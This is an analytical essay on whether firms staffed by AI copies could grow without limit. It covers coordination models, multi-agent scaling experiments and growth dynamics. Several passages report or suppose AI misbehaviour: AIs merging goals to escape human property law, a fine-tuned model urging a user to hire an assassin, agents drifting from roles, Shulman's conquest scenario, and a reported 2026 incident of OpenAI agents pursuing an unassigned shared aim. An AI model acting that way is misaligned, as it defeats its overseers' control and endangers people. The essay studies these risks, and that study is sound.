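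Copies of an AI share goals in the required sense only if they all care about the same outcome, such as the profit of the whole company. Having the same weights doesn't guarantee this. Two copies of a selfish person would have identical characters but would still fight over the last place in a lifeboat. If a company tells one obedient AI copy to raise sales in the north and another to raise sales in the south, they may compete for the same delivery vans.

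Dai meets this requirement by making all the copies serve one person, but this works only if engineers can make them obey. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, warn that developers can't be sure what their AI agents are optimising. They also cite research challenging the idea that current language models have stable preferences that developers can steer.

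Specialisation would be a problem for Shulman's emulations. In a comment on his own essay, Dai notes that a company could give each job to a copy of whoever does it best, but those people would have different values. If it copied only one person, the copies would be worse at many of the jobs. He thinks that copies of an AGI could learn different jobs and probably still serve the same goals.

An experiment that Hadfield and Koh describe is evidence that teaching a model a narrow skill can change how it behaves elsewhere. Researchers gave a language model extra training to put security flaws into the code it wrote. Afterwards, it also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, which the original model didn't do. The training was deliberately harmful, so ordinary training in tax law might have no such effect. A company could reduce the risk by leaving the weights unchanged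 and giving each copy different instructions and documents, though the copies might then be less skilled.

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a group of AIs that might not share goals. Each learns from its own rewards and cooperates only because it suits them. Retraining them as a team could be hard, because the team's success doesn't show which member was responsible. When one member starts to learn a new skill, it may also get in the others' way, which lowers the team's reward, so the member stops learning the skill. Ngo expects such a group to pursue goals less consistently than a single AI of equal intelligence, though he adds that competition between members could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour.

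### AI systems that merge

In an earlier essay, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai suggests that AI systems with different goals could merge by combining their utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers it. If two AIs each wanted to maximise the profits of a different shipping company, they could build a successor that maximised a weighted sum of both companies' profits. Once the successor had taken over from them, neither side would have to worry about the other cheating.

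Hanson had hoped that robots would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property, which would let people live comfortably on their savings. Dai concludes that AI systems that merged wouldn't need laws to keep the peace, so they would have less reason to preserve the ones that protect human property. Dai also argues that an AI which lets humans shut it down or change it couldn't merge with one that doesn't, so safer systems might be at a disadvantage.

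Each AI would first have to check that the other was really handing over control. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical result from 2004 that shows how this might work for simple programs. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's code. If both submit the same program, and it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, neither player can gain by switching to a program that betrays, because the other player's program would detect the difference and betray too.

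Today's language models consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way. They also have no explicit utility functions to add together. Neither difficulty affects Dai's argument about companies, which requires only that many copies obey the same person.

### Communication and competition inside the firm

In a newsletter summary of Dai's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether differing interests are the main disadvantage of size. Shah said that when he worked at large companies, his interests didn't conflict with theirs, but their plans, if they had any, were too large and complicated to understand easily. Loyal AI workers might have the same trouble, because explaining the whole plan to all of them could take a lot of resources.

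Dai replied that a company with loyal workers could use the structure Hanson had described, with divisions that run like separate firms. The divisions would need to know no more about the overall plan than separate firms do. This is Williamson's selective intervention without its usual obstacle, because a manager can easily believe an owner's promise to leave a division alone if the two want the same thing.

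Shah objected that the divisions of one firm survive or fail together, so the firm can't learn as much by watching which companies succeed. He guessed that this effect was small. Dai answered that head office could keep separate accounts and close any division that lost money, unless the division was worth more to the rest of the company than it lost, which he admitted might be tricky to judge. Shah explained that he had imagined each division becoming the only producer in its field, so that head office would have no alternative to a badly run division, but he wasn't sure this would happen. If it did, the firm would face Rothbard's problem of having no outside prices to check its costs against.

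By the end, Shah was more convinced that agency problems hurt large organisations significantly more than anything else does, while Dai remained a little unsure. Hanson had said that even agents with identical values could coordinate quite badly, because many other factors matter. Dai had asked him what those factors were but got no answer. Neither Dai nor Shah had measurements. Williamson's 1967 model shows that garbled orders alone could limit the size of a firm even if all its staff were loyal.

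Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh warn that these mistakes could spread across an economy that relied on copies of the same agent. Their example is the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the crash worse.

### A model of competence and coordination

Imas and colleagues built a model that separates workers' coordination from their competence, meaning how good they are at their tasks. In their main example, the output per member of a firm with m members is

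L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^y × 1/(1 + m)

where L is the firm's competence and y is the average coordination of its members. The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The number φ sets how large this gain can be, and is 7/4 in the example. Members also gain by building on one another's work, which is the term with y in it. The last term represents the strain on their attention as they deal with more colleagues.

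To find the size at which output per member is highest, take the logarithm of the formula and set its derivative with respect to m equal to zero. This gives

φ/(1 + m)² = (1 − y)/(1 + m)

and so the best size is

m* = φ/(1 − y) − 1

| Coordination (y) | Best size | Output per member at that size, if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 5.7 |
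| 1 | none | rises towards 5.8 as the firm grows |
| Above 1 | none | rises without limit as the firm grows |

Competence doesn't appear in the formula for the best size because it multiplies output per member by the same amount at every size. If every member became ten times as competent, a firm of six would produce ten times as much, but six would still be the best size. By contrast, when y is already close to 1, a small improvement in coordination can greatly increase the best size, which doubles when y goes from 0.98 to 0.99.

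Imas and colleagues call AI with a coordination score above 1 "supercooperative". A larger firm made up of copies of such an AI always produces more per copy than a smaller one, but the advantage may be modest. At a score of 1.04, for example, growing from 1,000 copies to a million would raise output per copy by only about a third.

A firm can also grow past the best size with little loss of output per member. If y is 0.75, a firm of 12 produces only 4 per cent less per member than a firm of 6. A firm of 6,000 produces about 76 per cent less per member, but its total output is still nearly 240 times that of the firm of 6. As in Williamson's 1967 model, someone willing to accept the inefficiency could therefore go well past the best size. An owner of loyal copies might avoid the loss, because 6,000 copies could work as 1,000 separate teams of six. The model leaves out this possibility because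 it has no owners who control several firms.

### Four kinds of AI

The example begins with 14 people. Six are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six are writers, who score the reverse. All twelve score 0.75 at coordination. The other two are coordinators, who score 1 at both coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination.

A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores at coding and writing, so a low score at either task keeps it low. A firm of coders has a competence of 1.8, and a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers has 5. Two firms of six coders each would make 59.5 units in total, while two firms of three coders and three writers each would make 165.3. If each mixed firm adds a coordinator, the best firm size rises to seven and the total to 182. Merging the two firms into one of 14 would reduce the total to 175.7.

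Imas and colleagues call the benefit of combining different skills "mosaic intelligence". It can let a well-chosen team beat an AI that outperforms the average person. Adding copies of one AI doesn't help in the same way, because they all have the same weaknesses.

Once the example includes AI, any firm can rent as many copies as it likes at a fixed price. Firms sell in two markets. In the large one, buyers will take any amount at the same price. In the small one, the price falls as sales rise and reaches zero at 200 units. The results depend on which abilities the AI has.

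| Type of AI | Task skills | Coordination | Best size of an all-AI firm | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average, but not above the best human at everything | At least the human average, but below 1 | About 7 | All 14 people keep their jobs at lower wages |
| Supercompetent AI | Above every human | Same as minimal AGI | About 7 | Coordinators work with AI, while coders and writers serve the small market |
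| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best human at everything | Above 1 | No limit | One giant AI firm supplies the large market, and some coordinators lose their jobs |
| Artificial superintelligence | Above every human | Above every human and above 1 | No limit | One giant AI firm supplies the large market, and all coordinators lose their jobs |

Supercompetent AI, which is better than every human at every task, is the important case for the argument about loyal copies. Its firms are no larger than those of a mediocre AI, so we can learn little about how large an AI firm could grow by testing how well a single AI performs tasks.

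Limited demand can stop a firm from growing even if its workers are copies of a supercooperative AI. Suppose each copy scored 4 at both tasks and had a coordination score of 1.04. Between nine and ten copies could make 200 units, which is all that the small market would take even if the goods were free. Improving the AI further would reduce the number of copies needed. Imas and colleagues find that firms may grow enormously once coordination passes 1, then shrink because output per copy grows faster than sales. A firm that shrank this way would have few workers but could still supply the entire market.

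Firms that mix people and AI could grow in a self-reinforcing way. If half of a firm's members are people with a score of 0.75 and half are AI copies with a score of 0.95, the average is 0.85 and the best size is about 11. If AI copies made up nine-tenths of the firm, the average would rise to 0.93 and the best size to 24. Coordination matters more in a larger firm, so growth gives the firm a reason to replace people with AI. If the AI were worse at coordination than people, replacing them would instead hold back the firm's growth.

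### What the model leaves out

Imas and colleagues admit that the formula in their example is a little "ad hoc", and say that their scenarios aren't forecasts. The single number y combines communication, attention and conflicting interests, so the model can't show whether Dai or Shah was right about which matters most. It also doesn't explain why y would exceed 1. They suggest that AI might push y above 1 because copies can pass on everything they are working on and can share one objective. Whether it will is a question for experiments, and so far teams of AI agents fall well short of that threshold.

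They also expect regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a single firm from taking over a real market. The model omits most of these obstacles and lets anyone rent the best AI. It also lets an outsider replace the entire industry if the change makes nobody worse off. As a result, even a giant firm only breaks even, so it has no profit to spend on lobbying or weapons, and it can't cut anyone off from the AI it uses.

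The model therefore describes who produces goods in a competitive market, and doesn't show that the largest producer could control anyone else. A real company could be more dangerous than the giant firm in the model if it kept the best AI to itself, or much weaker if a government could seize its computers.

### Increasing returns to computing power

A large AI company might also have an advantage in training, regardless of how well its copies work together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, points out that a developer has to train a model only once and can then run any number of copies. It can therefore spend far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person.

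Developers can often use more computing power in training so that the model needs less of it later to do the same work. Let T be the computing power used in training and I the computing power used to run copies. If ten times as much training lets a model do the same work with 10^c times less computing power, and twice as many copies produce twice as much, then output is proportional to

I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier estimates put c at about 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At that value, a developer that doubled both T and I would get four times the output, because it would have twice as many copies and each unit of computing power spent on running them would achieve twice as much.

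This trade-off works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that returns can keep increasing while the ratio of T to I stays in that range, but not forever, because every product takes some minimum amount of computing.

The calculation also assumes that copies don't interfere with one another. Suppose instead that doubling the number of copies multiplied output by only about 1.5. If c were 1, doubling both T and I would still multiply output by about 2.3, so better training would more than make up for the interference between copies. If c were 0.5, doubling both would multiply output by only about 1.9, so the advantage of size would be gone.

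This advantage belongs to whoever trains the model. A thousand small companies could rent copies from one developer and share the cost of training through their fees. The developer might then become enormous while its customers stayed small.

Hadfield and Koh describe another possible advantage. AI agents produce data as they work, and a company can use this data to improve all of its agents. Skills learned in one industry may also be useful in others. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, an economy of specialised firms can suddenly become one with a few very large firms that operate in many industries when the cost of keeping many different capabilities in one organisation falls.

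Hadfield and Koh say that the obstacles to unlimited growth seem "intrinsic" to humans but not to AI. They offer this as a possibility for economists to study and have no data on AI firms. Koh also worked on the model of competence and coordination, so the two papers aren't independent support for the idea.

### Why AI might make firms smaller

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict that AI will break up large companies in some industries. They expect companies to replace much of their own staff and software with specialised AI agents hired from outside, such as one to check contracts and another to screen job applicants. Users would state what they wanted, and a minimal set of shared standards would route the work to competing suppliers. (This is Tassilo Klein, not the economist who wrote about selective intervention.)

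Large systems built from many separate services used to be expensive because engineers had to connect the services to one another. Connecting every pair of services in a system of 20 takes 190 connections, and adding a 21st service takes another 20. With a shared standard, each service needs only one connection, to the standard.

Klein and Wieczorek also argue that the need to keep expertise up to date favours outside specialists. If keeping up with changes in employment law costs $200,000 a year, a company that does this itself pays the full amount, while a specialist with 50 clients can spread the cost at $4,000 each. The saving is larger when knowledge goes out of date faster.

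Somebody still has to check the agents' work, and their theory depends on this staying cheap. In their model, the cost of checking a task that involves k agents is

b × k^γ + d × q × k²

where b and d are constants and γ is below 1 if the same tests can be reused for many tasks. The number q is the share of the agents whose results have to agree with one another. Suppose that b and d are both 1 and γ is 0.5. If q is 0.01, going from 4 agents to 16 roughly triples the cost of checking. If q is 0.2, it makes checking more than ten times as expensive.

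Klein and Wieczorek therefore don't expect their prediction to hold for a bank's central accounts or for safety-critical control systems, where everything has to match. Industries with stable knowledge, expensive equipment or strong network effects (the advantages a service gains from having more users) might become more concentrated. They propose ways to test the theory but have only anecdotes so far. They disclose that they founded a company that builds infrastructure for business AI agents.

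AI can make it cheaper both to manage a company and to buy from others, just as the telephone did in Coase's example. Klein and Wieczorek accept that cheaper management would favour larger firms, but argue that the rapid ageing of knowledge outweighs this effect. This is plausible for a company of people, who all have to learn the new rules. It is less convincing for a company of AI copies, which could update one model and spread the cost over all its divisions, as the specialist spreads it over its clients.

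Specialised agents from different suppliers wouldn't share one set of goals either. Shah made this point to Dai about a similar proposal by Eric Drexler, in which many narrow AI services work together. Dai agreed, and took it as a reason to expect competition to favour a single general system. Even if small firms won, they might all depend on a few companies that train models or own data centres. Klein and Wieczorek say these companies could become new giants.

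The evidence from existing companies fits both theories. Imas and colleagues cite findings that start-ups built around AI employ 25 per cent fewer people than others founded at the same time, and have fewer levels of management. Klein and Wieczorek would expect this, and so would Imas and colleagues as long as AI is much better at tasks than at coordination. The theories' predictions would differ clearly only if AI became very good at coordination.

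### Whether size would bring control

Dai thinks some governments may notice the advantages of putting everything under one AGI. They could nationalise their country's productive resources and have copies of an AGI run them for a leader or a small group. Countries that didn't do this would fall behind.

Shah doubted that a company could gain power in this way, because laws already stop companies from becoming too powerful. Dai replied that such laws exist partly because monopolies and bloated companies make a country less efficient, and that if mergers began to make countries more efficient, international competition would favour repealing them. He conceded that the laws also exist because voters fear concentrated power, and that this fear would remain. Shah was more worried about governments. For example, one with good enough AI propaganda might win every election however badly it governed.

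They also disagreed about how strongly countries compete. Dai recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy looked as if it might overtake theirs, though he admitted that this was also a reason to be wary of predicting the future from theory. Shah answered that an inefficient country doesn't disappear as an inefficient company does, so without war nothing forces it to copy its rivals. Dai thought such a country would survive but gradually lose resources and bargaining power.

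Ngo raised further objections when Dai asked him to read the essay. He expected AGIs to differ so much in intelligence that lower coordination costs would hardly matter. He also thought people would ask how anyone could know that the AGI was safe to put in charge of everything. If all the copies obeyed one person, it would be hard to persuade a country to adopt Dai's plan, because doing so would make that person a dictator. Ngo added that countries with such capable AI would be so rich that economic competition between them might be weak. These objections apply less to a state that is already a dictatorship than to one where the public has a say.

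In a passage that Dai quotes, Shulman describes how greater efficiency could lead to conquest. An economy of emulations might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed self-sacrificing copies could quickly become much richer and better armed than countries that banned them. Those countries might have to drop their bans. With a large enough lead, the first country could disarm the others. Shulman adds that a society dominated by superorganisms might be much more willing to risk enormous casualties.

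But this requires one side to pull far ahead. If five countries had equally good AI and similar numbers of chips, each could hand its economy to copies of one system. All five would become richer, and power might become very concentrated within each, but none would gain an advantage over the others.

Economies of scale can widen an existing lead. Under Epoch AI's formula with c equal to 1, a country with twice as many chips as its rival would produce four times as much. With only 5 per cent more chips, it would produce about 10 per cent more, which is unlikely to be enough to overpower its rival.

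## How well teams of AI agents work together so far

The useful size of a company of AI copies depends on how much each extra copy adds. Researchers have begun to measure this with AI agents, language models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as web search and reacting to the results. Agents in a team can divide a job, check one another's work or vote on an answer. In experiments so far, teams have shown clear diseconomies of scale on some tasks and large gains on others.

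### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. They tried four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, one agent acts as manager, hands out the work and checks the results.
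- In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a manager, but its members can also talk to each other.

A team could use the same total amount of computing as a single agent, so each member had less than an agent working alone. The table shows how the average success rate changed when a team replaced a single agent.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralised team |
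|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The changes are relative, so the 70 per cent fall in Minecraft was a drop in success from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent. All four kinds of team did at least 39 per cent worse there. Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average effect was close to zero.

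The finance tasks are easy to divide. One agent can read a company's official filings while another looks for news about regulation and a third studies the company's operations. The manager then combines their findings. A single agent had to do these things one after another, and it often searched too narrowly.

The steps of a Minecraft task have to happen in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe and a second check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did the crafting, and the team's messages used computing power that it needed for the task itself.

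Kim and colleagues think the fixed computing budget explains much of the loss. In Minecraft, keeping track of the situation uses up most of an agent's budget before it can tell the others anything. An owner who could pay for more computing might therefore lose less. The experiment compares two ways of spending the same budget, so it doesn't measure how much an extra copy adds when it comes with extra computing. The gains in finance are impressive because the teams got them without extra computing.

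Teams also tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, since there was less room to improve. Office tasks were a partial exception, with decentralised teams doing 5.6 per cent better than single agents. The threshold is based on only six sets of tasks, so it is hard to know how widely it applies. Kim and colleagues' formula for predicting success accounted for only 37 per cent of the variation in the results they held back to test it, although it picked the best arrangement in 87 per cent of those cases.

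### What the figure of 17.2 measures

Imas and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' finding that uncoordinated teams amplify errors up to 17.2 times. The figure is an estimate, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that the teams fail at 17 times as many tasks. Independent teams score worst on it, which is odd, since their members never communicate.

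The difference in failure rates was much smaller. Single agents failed 53.4 per cent of the time on average and independent teams 63.0 per cent, about 1.2 times as often. Centralised teams had an error amplification figure of 4.4 but failed about as often as single agents. Once Kim and colleagues took other measurements into account, error amplification by itself no longer helped predict which teams would do well.

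Checking reduced some kinds of error. Agents that worked alone forgot facts they had already established in 16 to 25 per cent of cases, and adding a manager reduced this to about 8 per cent. But hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for who talks to whom, had the most trouble with misread messages and conflicting assignments.

### The cost of messages

An agent working alone has everything it has seen in a single record. In a team, each agent has to summarise what it knows for the others, and the summary leaves things out, much as reports do on their way up Williamson's hierarchy. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) needed for a task grew faster than the number of agents. With n agents, it was roughly

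2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, while a single agent actually took 7.2. Kim and colleagues conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. But when they tested teams of one to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller team size in decentralised teams.

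*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern. (LLM stands for large language model.) As teams grew, results first improved and then got worse, while the amount of text the agents processed rose with the square of the number of agents. Results worsened most on logic tasks. Going from one agent to eight reduced the accuracy of one Llama model by about 27 per cent, apparently because the agents' lines of reasoning interfered with each other. On factual questions, larger teams sometimes recovered part of an early loss because their members contributed different knowledge.

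Kaldor thought the single mind at the top of a firm limits its size. These teams are too small to test that idea properly, but one result doesn't fit it well. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams that searched the web. Teams with strong workers did better than teams with a strong manager, whichever company's models they used, so the manager's ability seems to have mattered less than the workers', at least in teams this small.

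### Why identical agents add so little to a debate

Early results were more encouraging. *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) claimed that adding agents generally improves performance. Its method gives every agent the same question and picks the most common answer. The gains grew as tasks got harder, up to a point, and then shrank.

Voting makes a team more accurate if the agents make different mistakes. Suppose each agent is right 70 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among three agents will be right 78 per cent of the time, and a vote among eleven will be right 92 per cent of the time. If the agents always give the same answer, a vote among eleven will still be right only 70 per cent of the time.

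Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how close copies come to that second case. (Max Ringelmann found that people pulling on a rope each pull less hard as the group grows.) They used a standard formula from statistics. If N agents have a correlation of ρ between their answers, where 0 means independent and 1 means always the same, the number of independent agents they are worth is

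N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between agents (ρ) is 0.5, thirty agents are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and no number of agents can be equivalent to more than two. A team can exceed this limit only if the correlation falls as the team grows.

One experiment tested teams of up to thirty agents, mostly copies of a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B. Each agent answered a question on its own, then saw the others' answers and revised its own twice. As a control, some agents saw only their own earlier answer, and others saw answers to unrelated questions.

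On hard multiple-choice questions, thirty debating agents produced no more variety than one. Debate contributed little to this, since the correlation between the agents was already about 0.97 beforehand. On hard arithmetic problems, the copies began with more varied answers, but debate reduced thirty agents to the equivalent of 1.8. The control groups were equivalent to about six agents, though much of their extra variety was different wrong answers. Even in the control groups, doubling the effective number would take roughly sixteen times as many agents.

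Debating agents corrected more mistakes than they introduced. But letting an agent reconsider its own answer raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and debate did at most 3 points better. In teams of identical models, most of the benefit that people attribute to debate seems to come from agents reconsidering their answers.

Mixing different models was the only change Bertalanič and Fortuna tried that raised the ceiling on team performance. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) likewise attributes gains to the number of distinct sources of information in a team, and finds that adding identical agents soon stops contributing new information. But mixing can also make teams worse. In Kim and colleagues' web search tests, centralised mixed teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up only of the stronger model.

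These experiments show that a thousand copies of one model make a poor panel of experts. Every agent got the same question, so the experiments show much less about how well copies would divide up work. A copy that adds no new opinion can still serve another customer or test another part of a program.

### How ready-made teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven existing systems on more than 200 tasks, with six experts reading records of what the agents had done. The systems failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks. The paper sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poor instructions or design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. Redesigning the teams improved performance by up to 15.6 per cent.

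A high failure rate is evidence of diseconomies of scale only if a single agent would have done better on the same tasks. The seven systems also ran on different sets of tasks, so the gap between failure rates of 41 and 87 per cent may reflect the difficulty of the tasks as much as the quality of the teams. More relevantly, Cemri and colleagues observed that teams often did only slightly better than single agents on popular tests.

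A much larger collection suggests that teams fail in a limited number of ways. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories and 26 specific ones. A random sample of 50 runs contained all 6 broad categories. The sampling can't show whether the same categories will turn up with newer models, but if they do, engineers could work through them one at a time.

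### Teams of hundreds or thousands

In *Swarm scaling* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the risks of AI, estimated how much extra agents add to a team's output. According to Imas and colleagues, he found that output grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling a team would increase its output by 39 to 60 per cent. Adding agents gave only about half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. If the coordination score in Imas and colleagues' formula were equal to Ord's exponent, the most efficient team would have only two to four copies.

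Total output would still grow without limit. If Ord's range held for a thousand copies, they would produce 28 to 110 times as much as one. That is a poor return for a company that pays for every copy, but Imas and colleagues point out that the estimate doesn't account for speed. A team that finishes in a day what one agent would finish in a month may be worth its cost in a race or a war.

In a September 2026 interview cited by Imas and colleagues, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10 per cent of recent AI breakthroughs to coordination between agents. He gave more weight to single agents' ability to carry out long tasks. This is one person's judgement, unsupported by measurements, but he works at a company with strong reasons to make teams of agents succeed.

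OpenAI has run thousands of agents in parallel on unsolved math problems. Its researchers say agents trained as a team easily start working separately, and then stop improving as a team. Ngo predicted a similar difficulty in 2020.

Large numbers of agents can achieve a lot without working together. If each of a thousand agents had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 per cent. The number of agents a company runs at once shows how much computing it can pay for and that its software can keep them all busy, but not that they cooperate or that twice as many would achieve more.

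Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the speed of research depends partly on how much effort a field can use at once, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Forecasts of very rapid progress usually focus on how quickly AI can supply more research effort, but they also need to account for this limit.

### Whether copies share a purpose

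Imas and colleagues point out that copies of an AI could in principle give each other everything they are working on. The teams in these experiments, however, only exchanged messages in ordinary language. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that after ten interactions, team members had only 34 per cent of their picture of the situation in common. Agents with the same goal can still work against each other if they disagree about the facts.

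The experiments are weaker evidence about whether copies have the same goals. Researchers gave each team a task and scored the result, so the agents had little chance to develop their own goals. Open conflict seems unusual. Stubborn disagreement was one of the rarest problems among the 3,211 failed runs. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, agents moved towards the majority, and some gave up correct answers.

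AI agents that agree during a short task may not stay loyal over months. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) note that agents don't consistently keep to their assigned roles in long conversations. They also cite evidence that a team is easier to manipulate than a single model, because one faulty member can affect the rest. A company staffed by copies of one AI might still need auditors to catch copies that had drifted from their instructions or been misled by an outsider.

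In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together during a security test towards a goal that nobody had assigned to them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the AI safety group Redwood Research and published a report in August. The incident supports the idea that agents can share a purpose without a human manager. They cooperated in a way that engineers had not designed, so the weak results of agent teams in laboratory tests may understate what agents can do together.

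It also counts against the argument from loyal copies, which assumes that agents share their owner's purpose. These agents pursued an aim that OpenAI hadn't chosen and, according to Imas and colleagues, acted on shared false beliefs. If an owner relied on a million copies, they could all go wrong in the same way. This matters more for the risk of a takeover than the losses in Minecraft do, because even inefficient agents can be dangerous if enough of them act on the same unwanted aim.

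### How quickly the results date

Most of the systems Cemri and colleagues examined used models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' main experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, while Kim and colleagues were still working, so they had to leave it out of two of their six sets of tasks.

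Some of these findings may still hold for future models. Kim and colleagues report that the same kinds of team tended to do best with newer models, and tasks whose steps must happen in order will remain hard to divide among agents. Other findings depend on how agents are built today. Kim and colleagues point out that future agents might exchange their internal states directly, which could avoid much of the work of writing and reading messages.

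Nobody has published a long series of comparable measurements across generations of models. Imas and colleagues recommend measuring how output changes with the number of identical copies while each copy keeps the same amount of computing. This would separate the effect of adding copies from the effect of giving each copy less computing, two effects that Kim and colleagues' design combines.

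## Why a lead in growth has not become a lead over everyone

An organisation can become larger than all the others combined, even if it is inefficient, as long as it keeps growing faster than they do. If a company made up 0.5 per cent of the world economy and grew by 10 per cent a year while the whole economy grew by 3 per cent, it would make up half of the economy in about 70 years. Many companies have grown that fast for a decade, but none has kept it up for long enough.

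### Why companies don't keep outgrowing the economy

The economist Edith Penrose gave one reason in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). She thought a firm's need for managers limits how fast it can grow, but not how large it can become. New managers have to learn how the firm works, and only its existing managers can teach them. If ten experienced managers can train one newcomer a year without neglecting their own work, the management team can grow by about 10 per cent a year. A firm that hires faster will run badly until the newcomers are trained.

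At 10 per cent a year, a company could still take over the economy within a lifetime, so Penrose's limit explains only why this can't happen quickly. The limit would also be much weaker for AI, because a company could copy an experienced AI manager as fast as it could get computers to run the copies.

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size. If Gibrat's law is right, firms become large mainly through a run of good years. Suppose 1,000 firms start at the same size, and each grows or shrinks at random by around 20 per cent a year. After 25 years, the largest will probably be about 25 times the size of a typical one, but no more likely than the others to grow the next year. Later studies found that the law is only roughly true, and that small firms that survive tend to grow faster than large ones.

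Many firms don't survive. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp and colleagues studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. Roughly half disappeared from the market within a decade, and older companies were about as likely to disappear in any given year as younger ones. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 100 would last the 70 years in the example above. Many of the companies disappeared because another company bought them, so their factories and staff often carried on under a new owner.

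### When growth widens a lead

If firms or countries of every size grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes don't change. Suppose one country produces 1.5 units of output and another produces 1. If both grow by 3 per cent a year, they will produce about 29 and 19 units after a century, and the first will still be 1.5 times as large.

The larger country will pull ahead if being larger makes it grow faster. This happens under superexponential growth, where an economy's percentage growth rate rises with its size. In a simple version, the growth rate is proportional to output Y, so output changes at the rate

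dY/dt = Y²

A country that starts with output Y₀ will then produce Y₀/(1 − Y₀t) at time t.

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.66 | 150 | 2.9 | 51 |

At t = 2/3, the leader's output becomes infinite, while the follower's has only tripled. A real economy would run short of energy or materials first, but the leader could be overwhelmingly larger by then. The follower reaches each level of output exactly one-third of a time unit after the leader, and this fixed delay produces a wider gap in output as growth speeds up.

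The calculation assumes that each country uses only its own ideas. If both draw on a shared stock of ideas that grows with their combined output, each country's output changes at the rate

dY/dt = Y × (combined output)

Their percentage growth rates are then equal, so the ratio stays at 1.5 however fast they grow. Both also gain from sharing. At time 0.3 they produce 6 and 4 units, compared with 2.7 and 1.4 if they keep their ideas to themselves.

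In practice, countries can use some of each other's ideas. Let s be the fraction they can use, so that each country's growth rate is its own output plus s times the other's. The table shows how much the follower has grown by the time the leader is three times its size.

| Fraction of the other country's ideas that each can use | Growth of the follower before the ratio reaches 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 times |
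| 50% | 16 times |
| 90% | About 270 million times |
| All | The ratio never reaches 3 |

If ideas spread easily, growth would probably reach physical limits long before the leader got far ahead of the follower. Whether a country can outgrow everyone else therefore depends largely on how well it can keep others from using its ideas.

### Britain's failure to keep its inventions

Britain had the best chance to keep its technology to itself during the industrial revolution, and it tried. British law barred skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorised how the machines worked and sailed to the United States in 1789. He was soon building them in Rhode Island.

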